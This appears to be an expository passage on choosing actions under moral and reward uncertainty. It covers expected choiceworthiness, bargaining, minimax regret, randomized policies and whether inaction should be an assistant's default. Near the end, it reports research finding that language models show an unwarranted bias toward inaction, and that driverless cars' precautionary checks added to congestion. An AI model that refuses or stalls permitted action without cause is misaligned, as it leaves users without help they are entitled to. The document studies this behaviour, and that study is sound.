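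MacAskill and Ord defend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average in Susan's table. An option's choiceworthiness on a given theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average over the theories, weighted by our credence in each (how probable we think it is). The option with the highest average may be best on no theory, but the rule gives no extra weight to compromise.

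MacAskill and Ord's main argument is that we already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. Suppose a bet pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit is fixed by necessity, as moral truths are supposed to be, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for the bet.

They also imagine Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

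Brian Weatherson, who rejects norms of this sort, replies with an example about self-interest. Bob doubts that looking at beautiful art would do him any good, but he isn't certain, and visiting the gallery would have no downside. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking straight home. MacAskill and Ord answer that if Bob gets nothing from the visit, he loses time he could have spent on something he enjoys. They think that if two routes home differed only in that one passed great buildings, he should take that one.

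Kaczmarek and colleagues dispute the comparison between moral and ordinary uncertainty. The outcomes of a casino bet can be averaged in dollars, but moral theories may have no common scale. They also think a person torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise instead of a good gamble, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness often rules out compromise.

One of their examples is Jane, who has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills is worth five times a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 percent credence in a theory with the opposite ratio. If the two theories use the same units, giving everything to deworming has the highest average value, though many people would want to divide the money. That preference is weaker evidence against the rule than a preference for gambling with the vial would be, because dividing the money doesn't protect Jane against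 a disaster.

### My Favourite Theory

Under My Favourite Theory, a person should act on the moral theory in which she has the most credence. Gustafsson and Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. The rule never selects an option that the favorite theory ranks below another available one, so it rules out Jackson-style compromises between theories. Susan has equal credence in her two theories, and Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties bars her from following whichever one she has violated more recently. That may lead her to give the vial to Anne or to Charlotte, but never to split it.

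The rule is attractive because it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories. Critics object that it therefore ignores how much is at stake. For example, it recommends an act that is slightly better than the alternative on a theory with 51 percent credence, even if the act is gravely wrong on a theory with 49 percent credence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection assumes the two theories' stakes are comparable, which a defender of the rule doubts.

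The rule also depends on how we count theories. MacAskill and Ord describe Tracy, who is 98 percent sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she gives 1 percent credence to each of 98 versions. She gives the remaining 2 percent to utilitarianism, which makes it her favorite theory, even though the act that is right under utilitarianism is wrong under all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

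Gustafsson replies that the objection rests on one of two assumptions. One is that the versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The other is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that rule has a serious defect.

MacAskill and Ord illustrate that defect with Ursula, who is divided almost evenly among three theories.

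| Theory | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | A′ | C | B |
| Theory 2 | C | B | A | A′ |
| Theory 3 | B | A | A′ | C |

Ursula starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for C, and then C for A′. Each swap is an improvement on two of the three theories. If she makes all three swaps, she ends up with A′, which is worse than A on every theory.

My Favourite Theory avoids this trap, but Gustafsson later found a related one and abandoned the rule. Suppose Ann has equal credence in two theories and expects news that will raise her credence in one of them to 60 percent. After the news, she will choose between a steady option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that became more likely and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the bold option whatever the news is.

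If theory 1 is true, the news will favor it with probability 0.6, so always being bold is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on theory 2. Always being steady is worth 4 on both. Ann's rule therefore commits her to a plan that is worse on every theory she takes seriously, and showing this doesn't require comparing units between theories. The same holds whenever the news shifts her credence by less than 25 percentage points.

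The steady plan is a compromise. On theory 1, the best plan is to be bold only if the news favors theory 1, which is worth 4.6 on that theory and 2.8 on theory 2. On theory 2, the best plan is the mirror image. By following her favorite theory at each step, Ann does worse on both theories than she would have with the steady plan. Gustafsson's simple case has the odd feature that the news also determines which choice she faces, but he gives a more complex case without it.

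### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, look for compromises without an exchange rate between theories. They treat the theories as if they were people negotiating over what to do, with a disagreement point that represents the result if the negotiation fails. For each option, they take the gain over that point on each theory, raise it to the power of the credence in the theory, and multiply the results. They select the option with the highest product, which is a weighted version of John Nash's bargaining solution. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten changes every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option is selected.

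In a direct conflict, each of the two options is best on one theory and worst on the other. Suppose that on each theory the best option has value 1 and the worst has value 0, and that failure to agree would leave both theories at 0. If p is the credence in the first theory, a lottery that gives the best option on that theory a chance of q has a credence-weighted product of expected values of q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p), which is highest when q equals p. So a person with 60 percent credence in the first theory should run a lottery that gives its best option a 60 percent chance, whereas under My Favourite Theory they would choose that option outright.

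A good third option removes the need for a lottery. If it is worth 0.7 on both theories, bargaining selects it for any credence in the first theory between 30 and 70 percent. At even credences, its product is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss between the other two options.

These results depend on the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no compelling way to choose it. It could be the worst outcome on each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, or the result of doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose dividing a person's resources among the theories in proportion to her credence in each. The disagreement point is then what happens if each share goes to the cause that is best on that theory.

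One example is a donor who is evenly divided between a theory that favors creating happy people and a theory that opposes creating anyone. Without a bargain, half her money would go to a fertility program and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Each theory assigns malaria nets a value of 3, compared with 10 for its favorite cause, so the bargain is to spend everything on nets.

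Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two objections to their own approach. One is that, if value rises in proportion to spending, the bargaining rule treats dividing a budget between fighting poverty and helping animals as just as good as tossing a coin and giving it all to one of them. Someone who wants to divide the budget would probably not be just as happy with the coin toss.

Their other objection is that the answer depends on whether we consider decisions separately or together. Jenny, who is evenly divided between two theories, has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a charitable budget on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people nearby.

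| Jenny's combined choice | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, so the four combinations are equally likely and their average value is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over the two decisions together, she lets the two die and gives to prevent extinction, which is worth 9 on both. By bargaining separately she misses a good compromise, much as Ann did by following a favorite theory. Nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once, so anyone using the rule has to choose which decisions to consider together, and that choice can change the advice.

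Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. The most plausible reason they see to disagree is that expected choiceworthiness can let a very improbable theory determine the choice if its stakes are enormous. They imagine a woman who is almost certain that insects feel nothing. She has read that about 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, more than a billion times the number of humans. She multiplies her tiny credence that insects do feel by that number, and so devotes nearly all her time and money to them. Bargaining is less prone to this result but not immune, since a theory has more influence on the agreement when, by its standards, failing to agree would be only a little worse.

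## Proofs about compromise actions and randomized choice

In the drug and mine-shaft cases, the safe option is nearly as good as the best one, but compromises are often worse than that. A short calculation shows how good a compromise must be before an assistant should take it, and when tossing a coin would be better.

### The threshold for a compromise

Let the garage be worth m under both rewards, and leave the rest of the boxes example unchanged. If the assistant gives reward 1 a probability of p, throwing the boxes away has an expected value of 10p, unpacking them has 10(1 − p), and the garage has m whatever p is. The garage is at least as good as throwing the boxes away when p is at most m/10. It is at least as good as unpacking them when p is at least 1 − m/10. So it maximizes expected value when

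1 − m/10 ≤ p ≤ m/10

At m = 9 this range runs from 10 to 90 percent, so an assistant should choose something other than the garage only if it is more than 90 percent sure what the user wants. At m = 6 the range runs from 40 to 60 percent. At m = 5 it shrinks to the single point p = 1/2, and below 5 the garage is never the best choice.

A compromise can be optimal even if it suits one reward better than the other. Suppose the garage is worth m₁ under reward 1 and m₂ under reward 2, each between 0 and 10. It is optimal for some belief exactly when m₁ + m₂ is at least 10. If the sum is at least 10, an assistant that considers the rewards equally likely expects at least 5 from the garage and exactly 5 from either throwing the boxes away or unpacking them. If the sum is smaller, the assistant can throw the boxes away with some probability q between m₁/10 and 1 − m₂/10, and unpack them otherwise.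 The expected value is 10q under reward 1, which is more than m₁, and 10(1 − q) under reward 2, which is more than m₂, so the garage isn't optimal for any belief.

### Pearce's lemma

The same pattern holds for any finite set of actions and candidate rewards. An action is optimal for some belief exactly when no mixture of other actions strictly dominates it. A mixture chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, and it strictly dominates an action if its expected value is higher under every candidate reward. The result is called Pearce's lemma, after a 1984 paper by the economist David Pearce. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) also credits the statistician Abraham Wald, for work from 1949.

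One direction is easy. If a mixture does better than an action under every reward, it also does better on average under any belief. The mixture's average can't exceed that of its best component, so for each belief, some single action also does better on average than the original action.

The proof of the other direction uses a game in which the assistant picks a mixture to replace action a and an adversary picks a belief. The assistant's score is the expected gain from the replacement. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest score the assistant can guarantee equals the lowest upper limit the adversary can put on the score. If no mixture strictly dominates a, the assistant can't guarantee a positive score. There is therefore a belief under which no replacement has a positive expected gain, so a is optimal for that belief.

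The lemma extends to whole policies if the candidates differ only in their rewards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lists each policy's values under all the candidate rewards and proves that these lists form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. So a policy is optimal for some weighting of the rewards unless another policy beats it under all of them. If the candidates also differ in the effects of actions, this conclusion can fail for policies that choose the same way every time they reach a given state.

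An observer who sees only a sequence of actions needs more care in judging whether it was reasonable. In an example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a chief executive can invest 1 in a project and later another 1, and the completed project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. Investing once and then pulling out loses 1 in either case, so never investing dominates that sequence. The sequence still makes sense if the first news was good and the later news was bad. Similarly, an assistant that expects to learn something before its next move may have a good reason to make a move that looks wasteful under every candidate reward.

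### Planning for the average reward

An assistant that maximizes expected value, and has no prospect of learning more about the reward, can replace its whole list of candidates with one reward. It weights each candidate by its probability, takes the average, and plans for that. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove this, adapting an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its visit counts, and those counts don't depend on which reward is true. So we can average the rewards first and add them up afterwards:

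E[V_R(π)] = V_R̄(π), where R̄ is the average reward

In the hall, each action's value under the average reward equals its expected value in the original table. An assistant certain of those values would also move the boxes to the garage, so maximizing expected value adds no extra caution when the candidate rewards disagree strongly.

The shortcut of planning with the average reward fails when the assistant can learn from the rewards it receives. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the assistant chooses between two actions at every step. The first yields 1 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, and the second does the reverse. If the two rewards are equally likely, either action yields an average of 0.5 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, every policy that ignores the rewards it receives has an expected value of 5. An assistant that observes its rewards can try one action, then keep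 it if it yields 1 or switch permanently if it yields 0. This policy has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.5. A planner using only the average reward would find no benefit in trying an action to learn which reward is correct.

An assistant that maximizes expected value never does better by randomizing than by taking its best single action. The expected value of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected values of its actions, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If m = 4 and the assistant considers both rewards equally likely, throwing the boxes away and unpacking them each have an expected value of 5, and so does choosing between them with any coin, fair or biased. If the assistant becomes 51 percent sure of reward 1, the expected value of throwing the boxes away rises to 5.1, while that of tossing a fair coin stays at 5.

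### What a coin guarantees

Flipping a coin can help an assistant that follows a worst-case rule. The table compares the options in the hall when the garage is worth 6 and when it is worth 4. For the coin, the last two columns show the lower of its average values under the candidate rewards, where each average is taken over how the coin lands.

| Choice | Expected value with an even belief | Lowest expected value | Largest expected regret |
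|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away, or unpack | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Fair coin between those two | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Garage, m = 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Garage, m = 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 8 |

At m = 6, the garage is the best choice under expected value, maximin and minimax regret, and the coin is no improvement. At m = 4, the garage has the lowest expected value apart from doing nothing, and no belief makes it optimal. An assistant limited to a single action would still choose it under maximin or minimax regret. If the assistant may randomize, the coin is better under both worst-case rules, because its largest expected regret is 5 and the garage's is 6.

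*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives a similar example with costs in three scenarios. Option x costs 4, 3 and 3, option y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret picks x if the planner can't randomize, but no probabilities over the scenarios give x the lowest expected cost. By Pearce's lemma, some mixture of options must therefore dominate x. Choosing between y and z with a fair coin does, with expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.

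Flipping a coin helps in the hall example because the two actions fail under different rewards. If a third candidate reward made both throwing the boxes away and unpacking them worth 0, the coin flip's worst-case expected value would be 0. The garage would then be the better choice by maximin if it were still worth 4.

Sometimes the best mixture includes the compromise. Suppose the garage is worth 8 under reward 1 and 3 under reward 2. The garage is optimal for some beliefs, since 8 + 3 is more than 10, but on its own it guarantees only 3. An assistant that uses the garage two thirds of the time and unpacks the boxes one third of the time can expect about 5.3 under either reward, which is more than the 5 from a fair coin between throwing away and unpacking.

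The game behind Pearce's lemma also shows how the worst-case rules relate to expected value. With m = 4, the highest expected value the assistant can reach is the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals the 5 that the coin guarantees. A maximin assistant that can randomize therefore does as well as an expected-value maximizer with the least convenient belief. For regret, the least convenient belief is the one that makes perfect information most valuable, because the lowest expected regret the assistant can achieve at each belief equals the value of perfect information there. The maximum of that value is 4 when m = 6 and 5 when m = 4, matching the table.

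Comparing waiting with a coin flip can also rule out waiting. In another example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a firm chooses between two technologies, one of which will pay 5 and the other 3. It can wait to learn which is which, but waiting multiplies the payoff by a factor δ below 1. Choosing immediately guarantees at least 3, so no belief justifies waiting if 5δ is less than 3. Choosing immediately by a fair coin flip has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is better, so in fact no belief justifies waiting if δ is below 4/5. If δ is 4/5 or above, waiting can be justified, for example if the firm initially thinks each technology is equally likely to be the better one and expects to learn the answer.

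### An improvement that only a randomized policy guarantees

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies an organization that already has a working policy and will replace it only with one that is sure to be at least as good. In the paper's example, the reward is known but the transitions (which states the actions lead to) are uncertain, with two possible models of the environment.

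| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 2 | 1 |
| Best policy that starts with action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Best policy that starts with action 2 | 2 | 2 |

Starting with action 1 improves on the existing policy by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, and starting with action 2 does the reverse. No deterministic policy guarantees any improvement, but choosing the first action by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2 in both models. Since the best deterministic guarantee is zero, Petrik and colleagues conclude that there is no general limit on how many times better the randomized guarantee can be.

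Whether randomizing is attractive in this example depends on the benchmark. A maximin assistant would start with action 2 and never randomize, because that policy is worth 2 in both models. Randomizing becomes attractive only when we compare each policy with the existing one, or with the best policy in each model. It can also help when the rewards are uncertain. In Grand-Clément's two-action example, choosing by a fair coin guarantees an average of one half per step, while always choosing the same action guarantees nothing.

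### Why randomizing can make the problem easier

Finding the single choice that minimizes maximum regret can be hard even when the problem is easy with known costs. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2018) cites the problem of picking k items out of n at the lowest total cost. If the costs are known, we can sort the items and take the cheapest k, but with just two possible lists of costs, finding the deterministic choice with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard. The same is true of finding shortest paths and assigning workers to jobs.

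Mastin and colleagues prove that if the underlying problem has an efficient algorithm, so does the randomized minimax regret problem, whether the possible costs form a finite list or each cost has its own range. A deterministic planner must either include or exclude each item, whereas a randomizing planner gives each item a probability of inclusion. Because these probabilities can vary continuously, the search over combinations becomes a linear program. The planner then converts the probabilities into a lottery over a manageable number of complete solutions. The randomized regret is never larger than the deterministic regret, because a randomizing planner can always put all the probability on one solution.

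With a finite list of candidate rewards, an assistant can use the same approach. It first solves an ordinary planning problem for each candidate to find the best value V*_R, and then solves one linear program:

minimize δ, subject to V*_R − V_R(π) ≤ δ for every candidate reward R

The unknowns are δ and the policy's visit counts, and V_R(π) is linear in those counts. Grand-Clément gives the equivalent program for maximin, which maximizes the lowest V_R(π).

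Even with randomization, the problem can remain difficult because a polytope of rewards may have far too many corners to list. Regan and Boutilier therefore build up the list gradually. They find the best policy against a few candidate rewards, search the whole range for the reward under which that policy has the most regret, add this reward to the list, and repeat. The policy is optimal when the search finds no reward that gives it more regret than the listed rewards do. Each search is itself a hard problem, with a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action.

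### Before and after the coin lands

Flipping a coin limits the user's expected regret, but not the regret they can end up with after the coin lands. At m = 4, the expected regret of 5 is the average of 0 and 10. If the assistant throws the boxes away and the user wanted the contents, the user loses 10, which is more than the 6 they could have lost with the garage.

This dispute goes back to 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described bets on urns and Howard Raiffa replied. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) used a version with two urns. One holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. A person bets on white, green or yellow and wins if a ball of that color comes out of its urn. Many people choose white, which has a 49 percent chance. No belief about the second urn supports this choice,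 because at least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50 percent or more.

Raiffa replied that such a person should toss a coin and bet on green for heads and yellow for tails. This wins half the time whatever the second urn contains, so it strictly dominates betting on white. Critics answer that once the coin comes up heads, the person holds a bet on green with unknown odds. If they disliked that bet before, they'll want to toss again or switch to white. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes a formal version of this criticism by Sophie Bade, in which people don't revise their beliefs about the urn after a toss unrelated to it.

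A person who can commit to the result avoids this problem. Kuzmics and colleagues offered some participants a coin bet that the experimenter would carry out. Some also watched videos. One explained that the coin wins half the time whatever the ball's color, and the other explained that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed. Of the 54 participants who saw no videos, 26 percent chose the coin and 37 percent chose white. Of the 56 who saw both, 55 percent chose the coin and 23 percent chose white, though both groups were small.

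A program can easily commit to acting on a random number, but the result still affects the user, who may want a reason for it. Grand-Clément notes that randomized policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments. The case for randomizing is stronger when the assistant makes many similar choices, because good and bad draws then tend to balance out.

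If a task divides into parts, the assistant may not need to flip a coin. Suppose the user wants either all of ten boxes thrown away or all of them unpacked, and each box is worth 1 if the assistant does what the user wants with it and 0 otherwise. Throwing away five and unpacking five is worth exactly 5 under either reward. Flipping a coin to decide what to do with all ten has the same expected value but risks getting 0. The compromise works only if the value of each box doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

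### Options on the menu and candidates on the list

Minimax regret is also odd in that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. In the earlier case of m = 6, the garage has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a clearance firm then offers to buy the boxes unopened, and selling is worth 18 under reward 1 and −7 under reward 2.

| Action | Regret under reward 1 | Regret under reward 2 | Largest regret |
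|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the boxes away | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Unpack them | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Move them to the garage | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Do nothing | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Sell them unopened | 0 | 17 | 17 |

An assistant that has to pick a single action should now throw the boxes away. Although the sale isn't chosen, it raises the standard under reward 1, which makes the garage look worse. Maximin and expected value with an even belief still favor the garage.

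Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option, which the rule doesn't choose. This worries them because public planners use the rule to choose between projects from competing firms, and a firm might submit a project just to help another one win. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a case in which three options tie and removing one of them breaks the tie between the other two.

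Combining the regrets differently doesn't solve this problem without bringing back probabilities. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimize a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets when there are at least three options. They prove that if changing a third option never affects how such a rule ranks the other two, the rule is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some assignment of probabilities.

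Defenders of minimax regret accept a weaker condition, under which a new option that is never strictly the best can't change the decision unless it is chosen. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this condition to characterize a version of the rule for choices made over time. The sale matters in the hall only because it raises the best available value under reward 1 from 10 to 18. If the sale is a real opportunity, a user who wanted the boxes gone loses more by missing it. The objection is therefore stronger when someone can add options to influence the assistant than when the environment fixes the options.

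Worst-case rules are also sensitive to the list of candidates. Suppose we remove the clearance firm and add a third reward, under which the user wants the boxes left where they are, so doing nothing is worth 10 and everything else 0. The largest regret is now 8 for doing nothing and 10 for the garage, so a minimax regret assistant that picks a single action leaves the boxes in the hall. Maximin leads to the same choice. The new candidate has this effect even if it is extremely unlikely. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

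They suggest using a range of beliefs instead of a single belief or none. The planner sets limits on the probabilities and picks the option whose expected value is highest under the belief, within those limits, that is least favorable to it. If the assistant gives the third reward a probability of at most 5 percent, the garage has an expected value of at least 5.7, while doing nothing might be worth only 2. The garage is again the better choice, and the assistant doesn't have to say how likely rewards 1 and 2 are.

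### The scaling problem

Every rule so far compares numbers from different candidate rewards, so its answer can depend on how those rewards are scaled. Turner points out that multiplying a reward by 10 leaves its optimal policies unchanged but turns a regret of 1 into a regret of 10. Adding a constant to every value under a reward also leaves its optimal policies unchanged. The table shows what happens at m = 6 for an assistant that has an even belief and picks a single action.

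| Change to reward 1 | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Garage | Garage | Garage |
| Triple every value | Throw away | Garage | Throw away |
| Add 20 to every value | Garage | Unpack | Garage |

Adding 20 affects maximin because the lowest value of every action now comes from reward 2, so the assistant optimizes only for that reward. Anderson and Zachary find the same problem in planning electricity supply. Some scenarios include large costs for hydrogen infrastructure that are the same whatever the planner builds, and a rule based on the highest total cost depends mostly on those scenarios. Regret removes any cost that is the same for every option.

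Minimax regret's advantage over minimizing the highest cost may be modest without such lopsided scenarios. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the other rule.

The tripling leaves the maximin choice unchanged only because the assistant can't randomize. If it could, the maximin policy would be to unpack the boxes with probability 6/11 and otherwise use the garage, which guarantees an expected value of about 8.2. Before the tripling, the maximin policy was to use the garage every time, even if the assistant could randomize.

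For an assistant that maximizes expected value, an error in a reward's scale has the same effect as an error in the probability assigned to it. When the odds are even, tripling reward 1 leads to the same choice as leaving the rewards alone and raising the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of reward 1. Better evidence about which reward is true won't fully correct a mistake about how much each one matters.

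Turner proposes a measure called proportional regret, which divides regret by the difference between the best and worst possible values under the same reward. The garage's proportional regret is 40 percent in all three rows of the table, because the measure doesn't change when we rescale a reward or add a constant to it.

Proportional regret gives every candidate that ranks some options above others a range from 0 to 1, so a reward under which the choice barely matters to the user counts as much as one under which a mistake would be terrible. It also doesn't help if the candidates include both a reward and its opposite. A policy that gives up a share x of the range under one of them gives up 1 − x under the other, so its largest proportional regret is at least one half. Turner shows that even if the user can correct the assistant later, there is often no meaningful way to reduce worst-case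 regret.

A common unit can solve the scaling problem. If the candidates all measure the user's money or time, a difference in scale reflects how much is at stake, so the assistant should keep it. For rewards that come from separate guesses or separately trained models, the assistant needs other evidence of how they compare.

### When the rewards belong to different people

Suppose two housemates share the hall, and each reward describes what one of them wants. Then p becomes the weight the assistant gives to the first housemate's interests, because there is no single true reward to discover. Pearce's lemma still applies, so an option maximizes some weighted sum of the housemates' values exactly when no lottery would be better for both of them.

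At m = 4, each housemate expects 5 from a fair coin and gets 4 from the garage, so both have a reason to agree in advance to flip the coin. The coin is also fair to them, since each has an equal chance of getting their way. This fairness argument doesn't apply to two guesses about one person, because only people are owed equal treatment.

The scaling problem becomes one of comparing one person's gains with another's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) avoids this comparison by choosing language-model responses using only people's preferences between pairs of options. The margin for each pair is the number of people who prefer the first option minus the number who prefer the second. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that its average margin against any rival option is never negative.

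Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) argues for randomizing here because any fixed choice would arbitrarily favor one of three equally represented groups.

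*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a maximal lottery chooses a response with certainty when that response beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. This can be hard on a minority. Suppose 60 percent of a building's residents want the boxes gone, 40 percent want the contents, and everyone's second choice is to put the boxes in the garage. The lottery always throws the boxes away, even if everyone rates the garage 9 out of 10, because pairwise votes don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another.

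In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness. A maximal lottery used to choose among language models can favor ones that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. They propose a robust lottery, which optimizes the worst result over plausible shifts in the preference data. On large preference datasets, it gave more reliable win rates across the people who judged the responses.

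## Arguments for and against doing nothing as the default

The rules for choosing a compromise evaluate leaving the boxes in the hall like any other option. Many people would give it a special status, because an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants can at least avoid making things worse. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) defends this view for language models that use tools. A user can discard a mistaken chat reply before anything else changes, but a mistaken action has already changed something, and an early irreversible action limits later corrections. The argument is sound as long as doing nothing leaves things as they are.

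### Bewley's inertia rule

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't. Truman Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, builds a theory of choice on this distinction. His decision maker considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs of options unranked. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the decision maker keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

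Suppose the assistant in the hall rules out no belief about the two rewards. It then chooses an option only if that option is better than doing nothing under each reward. Moving the boxes to the garage is worth 6 under both rewards and doing nothing is worth 2, so the assistant moves them. It doesn't throw them away, because that is worth 10 under reward 1 but 0 under reward 2. It doesn't unpack them either, because unpacking is worse than doing nothing under reward 1.

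The rule gives less guidance when the assistant knows more. If the assistant is sure that the probability of reward 1 is between 30 and 70 percent, throwing the boxes away and unpacking them are each worth at least 3. All three alternatives to doing nothing now beat it under every belief in that range, but none beats another under every such belief, so Bewley's theory allows any of them. Bewley accepts that two people with identical preferences may choose differently, and suspects that this indeterminacy is a real feature of decisions under uncertainty.

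The order in which options turn up can then decide the outcome. Suppose the assistant, again ruling out no belief, could also stack the boxes on the landing, which is worth 7 under reward 1 and 5 under reward 2. If it has already settled on the garage when the landing becomes available, it keeps to the garage, but it would have stayed with the landing had it settled there first. Keeping to the first choice has the benefit of preventing a losing series of swaps like Ursula's.

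*SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software agents with uncertain memory, and adds a way to break ties. The agent may commit to an action only if the action is safe under every possibility it still considers. If several actions pass, it takes the one with the highest task reward after a penalty for side effects. If none passes, it looks for more information, and it defers when no further check seems useful enough. An assistant with several candidate rewards would have to average them or pick one before it could break ties this way.

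Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He says it would be equally rational to choose a plan that can't be ranked against the status quo. He also gives a case in which inertia and poor planning together leave someone worse off under every belief. A person borrows against an uncertain income without considering that they might later be offered insurance. When the offer comes, buying insurance isn't an improvement under every belief, so they decline. If they had allowed for the offer from the start, they could have borrowed slightly more, planned to buy a little insurance, and done better under every belief.

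### What happens when the assistant does nothing

For Bewley, the status quo is the decision maker's existing plan, so a driver who rejects a new route stays on the old one. Researchers who study cautious assistants usually define doing nothing differently. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the no-op has the same effect as switching the assistant off for one time step. The world keeps changing during that step, so the no-op has a value under each reward, like any other action.

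The table changes what happens if the boxes stay in the hall and keeps the values of the other three actions.

| Situation | Doing nothing, reward 1 | Doing nothing, reward 2 | Actions better under both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else happens | 2 | 2 | Garage |
| An ambulance crew needs to get through the hall | −20 | −20 | Garage, throw away, unpack |
| A cleaner will dump the boxes at noon and charge a fee of 1 | 9 | −1 | Throw away |

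When the ambulance crew arrives, delay is harmful whatever the user wants, and even a wrong guess is better than waiting. When the cleaner is on the way, delay is harmful only if the user wants the contents, because a user who wants the boxes gone will get that anyway, minus the fee.

The case with the cleaner also shows a weakness in the inertia rule. The garage no longer passes, because 6 is less than 9. The only departure from the default that passes is throwing the boxes away, which has the same result as waiting but avoids the fee. The rule preserves whatever would have happened without the assistant, even if that destroys something the user may want. The garage is still the best option under expected value with an even belief, maximin and minimax regret.

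A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how waiting can do harm. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests piled up and the slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment and is now revising them. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. The uncertainty was about the crossing rather than where passengers wanted to go, but a blocked intersection is bad for nearly every destination.

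Language models may also favor inaction for no good reason. *OMIT the Action* (2026) gave eight models two versions of each moral scenario, one framed around acting and one around not acting, and counted a bias toward inaction only when a model chose inaction in both. The bias appeared across the models, though its size varied a lot. Prompting a model to consider moral principles before answering yes or no could reduce it.

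### Treating the written reward as evidence

An assistant can also become cautious by considering how its instructions were written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and a target, and never thinks of lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may later drive through lava, because the reward doesn't penalize lava.

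Inverse reward design treats Alice's written reward as evidence about the reward she intended. The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behavior in the settings she tests:

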